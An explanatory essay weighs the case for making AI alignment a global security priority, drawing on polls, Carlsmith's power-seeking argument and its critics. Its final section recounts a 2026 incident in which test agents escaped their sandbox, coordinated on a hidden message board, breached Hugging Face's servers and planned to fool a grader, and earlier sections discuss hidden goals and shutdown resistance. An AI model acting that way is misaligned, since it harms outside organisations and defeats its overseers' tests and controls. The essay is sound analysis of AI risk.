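# Should AI alignment be a global security priority? The case for and the case against

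## What does it mean to make AI alignment a global security priority?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when nobody is checking. Many researchers, heads of AI companies and officials want the world to give this problem the money, talent and political attention that it gives to nuclear war and pandemics. Some opponents call the danger speculative or the work premature. Others think the money and people would do more good elsewhere, or accept the danger but doubt that the more theoretical research can succeed in time. The two sides often mean different things by "alignment" and "priority".

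### What alignment means

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. For example, the owners of a video site want viewers to be satisfied, but a computer can't observe satisfaction, so the engineers train the recommendation system to maximise clicks. Alarming videos get clicks, so the system recommends more and more of them, even though the company never intended to alarm viewers.

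Engineers at a video site can notice the problem and change the target. People who want alignment to be a global priority worry about AI systems that would be much harder to correct. The extreme case is superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would have a reason to hide that goal until nobody could interfere. People who take this possibility seriously call it an existential risk, a term that covers human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

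Now suppose the owners of the video site only ever wanted clicks. Is their system still misaligned? Researchers give different answers, because they use the word for several technical aims. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, separate three of them:

- Task reliability: a system is aligned if it does what its developers want. The click-maximiser passes.
- Social judiciousness: a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people actually use it, create or worsen undesirable social trends. A recommender that leaves people addicted or polarised fails, however well it hits its target.
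- Takeover avoidance: a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. The thing to align here is the goal that a very capable future system steers towards, which may differ from the goal its developers specified.

In the debate about global priority, "alignment" mostly means preventing an AI takeover. Work that serves one sense of the word can set back another. Training a model to make fewer factual errors is good for social judiciousness, because it then repeats less misinformation. Someone afraid of a takeover may object that the same training makes the model more competent, and wouldn't want it without specific countermeasures. Jha and colleagues also point to the European Union's AI Act, which refers to alignment with human intent without separating these senses. A regulator worried about a model that copies itself could order an alignment audit under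 such a law and get a check for demographic bias, or the reverse. A government could also double its alignment budget and buy very little protection against extinction.

It is unclear how often the aims conflict. The paper is conceptual and contains no measurements, and it leaves for later experiments whether reducing factual errors also makes a model better at scheming. It acknowledges that some work, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, can serve more than one aim.

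### The 2023 statement

The best-known text in favour of making alignment a priority is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, released on 30 May 2023. The signed statement is a single sentence that calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples.

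Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, had signed the statement. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also signed, but Meta's leaders had not. Other signatories included Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), signatories also included professors from Chinese universities and scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology.

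The sentence does not mention alignment. A misaligned system could cause extinction, but so could a person who uses an obedient system to design a pathogen, and making systems reliably do what their users intend would not prevent that. The signatories also did not commit to a particular remedy, since more research, regulation, slower development or an outright ban would all count as mitigation. They endorsed one global priority among several and did not specify how much effort it should receive. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, went further than the signed sentence and asked for the same level of effort that the world has put into nuclear risks.

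### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that alignment should be a global security priority may be claiming any of the following:

- the problem belongs among the world's gravest;
- the next dollar, or the next researcher, should go to it;
- security institutions, such as defence ministries and intelligence agencies, should handle it.

The 2023 statement is about gravity only, and each claim can stand without the others.

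Someone can consider misaligned AI as serious a threat as nuclear war and still prefer to spend additional money on other problems. They may think nobody knows how to turn money into a solution, or that existing funders already cover every worthwhile project. They may also want universities and civilian regulators to do the work because they fear a defence ministry would keep the results secret. Political scientists use "securitisation" to mean presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Someone can agree that AI threatens survival without supporting such measures.

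A donor, on the other hand, may think misalignment is a moderate danger, well below pandemics, and learn that a few researchers are close to a useful result but about to run out of money. That is a good reason to fund them, but not to consider misalignment one of the world's gravest problems or to involve the military.

A defence official might consider talk of extinction nonsense and think alignment research has all the money it needs, yet still insist that the ministry take charge of it because drones that misinterpret orders are a military matter. Rivalry between states can have a similar effect. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* suggests that Americans care strongly about keeping a competitive edge over China, and a government could put AI under its security agencies for that reason without considering the risk of extinction.

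### From a grave problem to the next dollar

Gravity does have something to do with where the next dollar should go, and the connection can be written down. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, usually compare problems by their scale, tractability and neglectedness. Loosely, these are how bad a problem is, how much of it a given increase in resources would solve, and how little money and labour it already receives for its size. In the exact version they are ratios, and their product is the good done by one more dollar:

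> good done per extra dollar =
> (good done per percentage point of the problem solved)
> × (percentage points solved per 1% increase in resources)
> × (percentage increase in resources per extra dollar)

The brackets hold scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The units cancel from each bracket to the next, which is why good per dollar is left at the end. Neglectedness enters through the size of the existing budget. A dollar added to a budget of *R* dollars raises it by 100/*R* per cent, so if a problem already has ten times as much money, the next dollar does a tenth as much good, provided the other two ratios stay put. (Holding tractability fixed amounts to assuming that every doubling of the budget solves the same share of the problem.)

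Economists call the good done by the next dollar its marginal value, as opposed to the good done by the average dollar. A donor deciding where to give that dollar has to compare its marginal value with its opportunity cost, the good it could do in its best other use.

Here is a comparison of two problems. All the figures are invented.

| Invented figures | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving the whole problem | 10,000 units | 2,000 units |
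| Scale: good per percentage point solved | 100 units | 20 units |
| Tractability: points solved per 1% more resources | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Current yearly budget | $200 million | $20 million |
| Neglectedness: budget increase from an extra $1 million | 0.5% | 5% |
| Good done by the extra $1 million | 100 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5 units | 20 × 0.1 × 5 = 10 units |

Problem A is five times as serious, but the extra million does four times as much good at problem B. If other donors raised A's budget to $2 billion, the extra million would do only 0.25 units of good there. The ranking would reverse, however, if A's tractability were 0.3 points per 1% instead of 0.05, because the extra million would then do 15 units of good at A at its current budget. It is easy to misjudge tractability by that much for an unsolved research problem, and being certain about the problem's scale would not correct the error.

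The formula works best for judging small additions of money to a problem that can be solved gradually. It works less well for foundational research, theoretical work that seeks principled reasons to expect an AI system to be safe, because an almost complete proof may be worth nothing. The ratios also depend on one another, since a field may be neglected because able people tried it and found it hopeless. And the formula has no term for who should do the work, so it can't be used to decide whether to give alignment to a defence ministry.

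### How far the public agrees

Pollsters have asked several groups whether they agree with the statement, using its own wording, and agreement has ranged from about 40% to 96%. Much of that variation is due to differences in who was asked.

A few days after the release, in June 2023, the think tank Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,407 US adults online and adjusted the results to match the population. It estimated that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. In July the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,001 US voters, with a margin of error of 3.3 points, and 70% agreed. This higher figure, the one that later writers tend to quote, comes from the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, the launch announcement of a think tank that commissioned the poll and campaigns for regulation. (The announcement gives both 83% and 86% for the share of voters who think AI could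 accidentally cause a catastrophe, so it is best not to lean on single points.)

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* (2023), a larger British government project, found less agreement that October. Deltapoll interviewed between 1,090 and 1,164 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States. Agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, and disagreement never exceeded 13%, so at least 47% of Germans took neither side. American agreement was therefore at most 56%, at least 14 points below YouGov's figure from three months earlier. Polls differ in whom they recruit and how easily they let people stay neutral, which may explain much of the gap. Opinion probably didn't shift that much over one summer. A British poll by Public First found a similar pattern, with 48% agreeing and 12% disagreeing.

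Two surveys at Harvard differ even more. For *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024) invited all undergraduates to answer questions in April 2024 and kept 273 responses after a reading check. About 40% agreed with the statement. The figure for all undergraduates may be a little lower, because computer science students were over-represented and students who had taken a class on AI were more likely to agree.

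In March 2026, by contrast, 93% of a Harvard audience agreed before a public event about AI and extinction, and 96% agreed after it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports these figures for 89 of the roughly 180 people who came. Soares was the speaker, and the event centred on a book he had co-written, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares think concern may have grown along with the technology since 2024, but their data can't show this because the audience had chosen to attend and only four of the 89 were undergraduates. The rise in strong agreement among the same people, from 73% to 85% in about an hour, is more informative, although Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure after a persuasive talk may explain some of it.

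Newer national polls have mostly asked about fear or the pace of development. Several appeared in September 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Blaze, on the right, reported this breakdown in *Poll* (2026), while Common Dreams, on the left, led with the total in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

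Polls on the pace of AI development also show a preference for caution. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% put safe and responsible development above staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% preferred to stay ahead. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI is moving too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). However, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows concern rising among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, but barely changing among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

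Yet few voters count AI among their leading concerns. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). AI Impacts, a research group that has collected such surveys, finds that people asked about specific threats worry more about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics than about AI, even though most agree with a statement that sets AI beside nuclear war and pandemics. Naming a cause of extinction also seems to raise the concern that people report. When YouGov asked Americans about the end of the human race without giving a cause, 43% were concerned, fewer than for several specific causes, including AI. These answers are inconsistent, because the general question covers every specific cause. Rethink Priorities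 warned in its 2023 poll that agreement with the statement might not carry over to specific policies, and 68% of respondents said they worried about AI in daily life only a little or not at all.

Misalignment is also probably not what the public chiefly has in mind. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most of the 2,051 adults surveyed feared models acting on their own, and even more feared people using them against others. Respondents who worry more about human misuse can agree with the 2023 statement and still prefer to spend the money on keeping AI away from people who would use it to do harm.

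## Could misaligned AI cause a global catastrophe?

In the main argument that misaligned AI could cause a global catastrophe, AI systems take power from humanity and keep it. A leading version is Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, would class this outcome as existential. It reserves "catastrophic" for disasters that strike roughly a tenth of the world's population but leave humanity able to recover.

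### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that have three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking and persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They also understand the world well enough to work out what they would gain from having power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

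Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last column multiplies the probabilities up to that point.

| By 2070: | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
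| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause, say, over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate for the difficulty of alignment is no higher than 40% partly because a company only needs a system that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, with whatever monitoring and limits the company keeps in place. Carlsmith does expect it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, because developers select systems by their measurable behaviour and neither directly control nor understand the systems' objectives. But Carlsmith also expects ordinary testing to expose many bad systems before release, unless they hide their objectives. A system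 would only do that if it had something to gain from being in use, and it would have to escape the notice of people looking for exactly this.

Carlsmith thinks that if alignment proves hard, misaligned AI is fairly likely to cause a trillion dollars of damage, about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina, because developers differ a lot in how careful they are and the careless ones put pressure on the rest. He is less sure that damage on this scale would grow into a permanent loss of human power. An AI system could cause this loss without an army, by paying or blackmailing people, influencing politics and coordinating with copies of itself, but people would be trying to stop it.

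### What moves the total

In April 2021, Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for the premises and got about 5%. He raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He never put much weight on the exact number. His central estimate in 2021 varied between 1% and 10% with his mood, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%.

Halving the probability of any one premise halves the total. Suppose someone in late 2026 is certain that developers can build APS systems and will want to. Replacing 65% and 80% with 100% raises the total from 5.1% to 9.9%. If they also double the probability that alignment is hard, to 80%, the total rises to 19.8%. But if they then decide that people would nearly always contain a rogue system in time, and lower the probability of disempowerment from 40% to 5%, the total falls to 2.5%. Even people who are sure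 the technology is coming can therefore reach very different totals, depending on how hard they think alignment is and how well they expect people to contain failures.

Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of premises can also push the answer too low. Each probability should assume that the earlier premises are true, which is easy to forget. If misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, then alignment has turned out to be hard and earlier warnings haven't worked, so something worse is more likely. People also hesitate to give any premise 99%, so a longer list tends to produce a smaller product. Carlsmith condensed the argument into three premises, rated them at 65%, 35% and 20%, and got about 5% again. He admits that this is a weak check, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

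He would add a percentage point or two because the catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true. But some of his other doubts point towards a lower number. Most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it, and he suspects that visions of the future this specific usually turn out wrong.

### Why an AI system would seek power

Suppose a company gives an AI agent the goal of delivering as many parcels as possible. The agent could deliver more with more money and computers, and it would deliver none if somebody switched it off. Almost any other goal, such as curing a disease or winning lawsuits, is also easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown, so agents with very different goals may all end up gathering resources and resisting shutdown. This is called instrumental convergence. Carlsmith thinks it makes misaligned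 agents different from other technological dangers such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that people use the idea to support a much stronger claim than it can bear. He separates three claims:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as money or survival, would help a wide range of agents reach their goals.
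- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

Goal Realization is easy to accept, but the argument for an AI catastrophe depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which Thorstad thinks nobody has established. Most people would like more money, but very few want to rule the world. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

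Thorstad accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree, but some misalignment is harmless, such as slightly overvaluing green tea. A dangerous system would have to give very little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or so much weight to something else that disempowerment hardly affected its decisions. People who expect such systems point to experiments in which training went wrong. In one, the designers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignored the chests.

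Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That test is weak evidence, because a model can describe the right action without having any tendency to take it. Carlsmith argues that a chess system built to lose won't start trying to win when it is made more intelligent, even once it has learned what humans mean by "good" and "right". The OpenAI agents that hacked another company in the summer of 2026 could presumably have explained why hacking is wrong. Thorstad accepts that a system planning to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce it. His stronger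 argument is that no known case of a goal going wrong in a new setting comes close to the degree of misalignment a catastrophe would require.

Carlsmith's premises are also easier to satisfy than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, since a few deployed systems behaving this way could be enough, rather than a wide range of agents. He also counts the systems' combined effects, so humanity could lose power to many systems that each keep somewhat more money or computing power than anyone intended. But Thorstad can still fairly ask why even a few systems would go that far.

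### The attempt at a proof

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give instrumental convergence a mathematical basis. In a small version of their idea, a robot can either switch itself off or enter a room and settle in one of two spots, and its reward depends only on where it ends up. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. Switching off gets the top reward in two of them, so in the other four the robot does better by staying on. If the room had nine spots, switching off would be best in only one case out of ten.

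Turner and colleagues extend this kind of counting to a broad class of decision problems. They define the power that an agent has in a state *s* as

> Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V\*(*s*) is the total reward from the best plan that starts in *s*. R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which the definition subtracts because power should only cover what the agent can still bring about. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

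Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent has at least the same options in one state as in another, it has at least as much power in the first state under most ways of shuffling the rewards (strictly, at least half of the shuffles that make a difference). Under similar conditions, moving towards more options also tends to be the best plan. An agent that is shut down has no further options, so avoiding shutdown is better under most shuffles. They conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources to the detriment of everyone else.

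Thorstad points out that this last step, the one that matters, is only a conjecture. "Power" in the formula means being well placed to reach one's goals, and an agent trying to save the whales can have plenty of it. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that disempowering humans might even close off some of an agent's options, because it could leave fewer agents to interact with.

Thorstad also uses the counting argument to reach the opposite conclusion, by replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the robot can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than the room, so by the same theorem most shuffles would send the robot there. Engineers could then make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems implausible because a sophisticated agent would treat one sheep-counting state much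 like another, then the number of states is not a good guide to what an agent would do about shutdown.

Counting possible goals also ignores how an agent acquires its goals. Someone who helps an old woman across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead. Most random rearrangements of their values would favour one of those crimes, yet nobody concludes that they avoided becoming a criminal by luck.

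These objections seriously weaken the theorems as a case for catastrophe. They weaken Carlsmith's argument less, because he deliberately avoided treating AI systems as maximisers of a mathematical function and relied on developers' poor control over what training produces. The two sides disagree about whether training will give AI systems roughly decent values, as upbringing does for most people, and Thorstad's example of the old woman assumes that it will. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as claims that evidence could support, for example that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, that some will develop misaligned goals, and that some of those will seek power.

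If Thorstad persuades someone to halve both the probability that alignment is hard and the probability of costly power-seeking, Carlsmith's original estimate of the risk by 2070 falls from 5.1% to about 1.3%.

### From a sudden jump to gradual progress

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the danger to a wide audience, based its argument on a scenario in which one AI system improves so quickly that it gets far enough ahead of everyone else to take over the world. Until then, it hides its goals and behaves well. Its developers can't learn by trial and error because the first failure they see is irreversible. For this to happen, progress has to be so fast that nobody catches up, the leading system has to be badly misaligned, and its developers have to fail to notice the misalignment.

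Later writers argued that catastrophe could happen without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. In 2019 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described companies and governments handing more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue measurable targets, until people can no longer steer the result. Carlsmith's premises don't require a jump either. Readers who find Bostrom's story far-fetched may find this easier to believe, but it raises a new difficulty, because gradual progress gives people years of smaller accidents to learn from. They can respond by recalling products, passing laws and signing treaties. Carlsmith notes that accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and that people have held off from cloning humans for ethical reasons.

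The gradual version therefore requires people to watch the problem get worse and still not fix it. Carlsmith thinks this could happen. If safe methods cost more or make a system less capable, careful companies fall behind careless ones unless they all coordinate. Some misaligned systems may also behave well for years after release, because seeking power openly isn't yet worth the risk of being caught. Grey and Segerie note that slow progress could mean a long period of recoverable disasters, while a jump could bring existential danger with little warning.

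A jump could also follow years of gradual progress, if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Carlsmith mentioned this possibility in 2021, and it is now seriously discussed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a September working paper on whether automating AI research could trigger an "intelligence explosion" and a November forecast of one in 2027. This scenario requires AI research to speed up a great deal once machines do it, without being held back by slow experiments or a shortage of chips. Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

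*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the most extreme current version of the argument. According to the summary in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the book argues that AI can exceed human ability, that the goals developers train into a system won't be the ones that matter once it can rewrite itself, and that engineers can't inspect the plans of a neural network they grew rather than designed. This amounts to setting the probabilities of alignment difficulty, costly power-seeking and disempowerment in Carlsmith's table all close to 100%. Someone who finds those probabilities overconfident can still accept Carlsmith's argument with the numbers he gives.

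### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about such outcomes since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of its 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives the number of people who answered this question as 1,321. According to DailyAI, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave very bad outcomes a probability of at least 10%, depending on how AI Impacts asked the question.

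AI Impacts published the next edition in September 2026, although the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, gives the details. The researchers sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. They got 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. When they pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents answered at least 10%, and 26% answered at least 25%.

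The doubling probably exaggerates the change. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. In 2023, up to 51% of respondents already gave at least 10% on one of the questions. Answers also varied very widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports a lower quartile of 1% and an upper quartile of 25% in the newer survey, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

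About nine in ten of those invited did not reply, and worry about extinction may have made researchers more or less willing to take part. The survey probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues it drew on. Katja Grace, who has led all four editions, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underrate the method, perhaps partly because an earlier write-up described it too briefly. Even with better sampling, though, the general question would still cover misuse of AI as well as misalignment, as the *Statement on AI Risk* does.

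Wording matters a great deal elsewhere in the same survey. AI Impacts asked when there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans, and the combined answer was 2042. For the equivalent question about automating every occupation, it was 2098. These sound like nearly the same event, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the answers are 56 years apart. If a change of wording can move a date that far, the survey's probabilities of extinction deserve some suspicion too.

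In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade a reasonable estimate, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", International Business Times reports. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and also got about 10%, but warns that their answers probably reflect published surveys.

Some surveys look more alarming than they are because they set a low threshold for "catastrophic". For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic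 risk* reported on another survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though people can want that for many reasons besides a fear of extinction.

### Where optimists and pessimists part ways

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted in December 2025) uses 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview series, to study what researchers who answer 1% and those who answer 25% disagree about. Several language models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, and labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or a value.

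They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, making 9,182 pairs, and the models classified 82% of the pairs as real contradictions. They then looked for root disagreements, meaning those that do not depend on any other disagreement in the pair.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers use it |
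|---|---|---|
| Causal beliefs | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about the risk from AI. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks that many good AI systems would protect people from a bad one, much as spam filters do now. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving and eventually modify themselves, and he points out that nobody gets a second chance after extinction. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. In Carlsmith's terms, LeCun mostly gives reasons to assign disempowerment a low probability.

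The most common pessimistic story among the guests, told by 12 speakers, is that a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals with no place for humans. Ten optimists saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and a smaller group argued that AI lacks the drives that would lead it to harm people, since engineers design it and it did not evolve. Koçak and colleagues describe the underlying question as design against emergence, meaning whether the makers of an AI system can anticipate what it will do or whether its abilities and failures go beyond what they can foresee. Carlsmith's premise about the difficulty of alignment depends heavily on the answer.

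Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and they may leave their values unspoken. The language models were meant to fill in unstated premises, and two human reviewers who checked 200 arguments at the extraction stage had no reservations about 196 of them. A separate project brought opposing experts together for months, which gave them plenty of time to bring up their values. It also traced the disagreement mainly to forecasts and beliefs about causes, though the experts' views barely converged.

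## What do the behaviour and accidents of real systems show?

Researchers who disagree about whether developers can predict what an AI system will do now have real cases to argue over. Between April and July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of at least four organisations while taking hacking tests. (An agent here is a language model that works through a task on its own by running commands on a computer.) Nobody had asked the agents to attack those organisations.

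### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

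OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and a research model that it never meant to release. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a practice program through one particular weakness and bring back a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do at full strength, and tried to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. But the agents found unknown security flaws in an internal service that they all shared, used it to reach the internet, and left each other messages there.

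Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board. Between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some acted as coordinators and gave the others assignments. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

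OpenAI states in its technical report that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they also copied some private test data into a public dataset. After Hugging Face locked them out, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI maintains that none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

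*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, a week after it had ended, despite earlier warnings. In late May an OpenAI team noticed an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led security staff to the same board, but the people on call advised that the test could keep running. A week later the agents knocked out the shared service by overloading it. OpenAI took it offline, closed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Its incident managers had not realised how much the agents were communicating, and the agents had a new board by 8 July.

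A gradual catastrophe would require a larger version of this failure. The warnings continued for about six weeks at a company that had a security team and a strong interest in avoiding embarrassment.

### What the agents were after

The best evidence of why the agents attacked Hugging Face is the reasoning they wrote out as they worked, which indicates that they were trying to pass the test. Many of them had tasks that may have been impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

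Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the practice programs. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way, so they set out to fool the grader. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for ready-made solutions. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks without the attack.

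Reward hacking is completing a task in an unintended way to collect the reward, and it can become a habit. Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train a model, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, including cheating that nobody noticed. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the system had become more common as the run went on, as had unauthorised messages between agents. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the later behaviour, but the increase suggests that the model had begun to acquire the habit before it took the test.

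Wijk and colleagues also looked at the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. They had AI systems sort the reasons into overlapping categories, and didn't have time to check the results carefully:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
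| Shared infrastructure or passwords in general | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The 66 agents in the third row matter for the argument about instrumental convergence because their task was to pass a test, and they began to collect computers and passwords that might be useful. This is good evidence for what Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit, at least in these models and under this kind of pressure. It falls far short of supporting his Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, since the agents showed no sign of trying to control people and collected the passwords to improve a test score.

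The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues excerpted suggest that some of the agents knew they were doing something wrong. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it too. A month earlier, at the end of July, Fortune (2026) had quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune also reported that the AI hadn't known it was hacking, which the transcripts make hard to believe.

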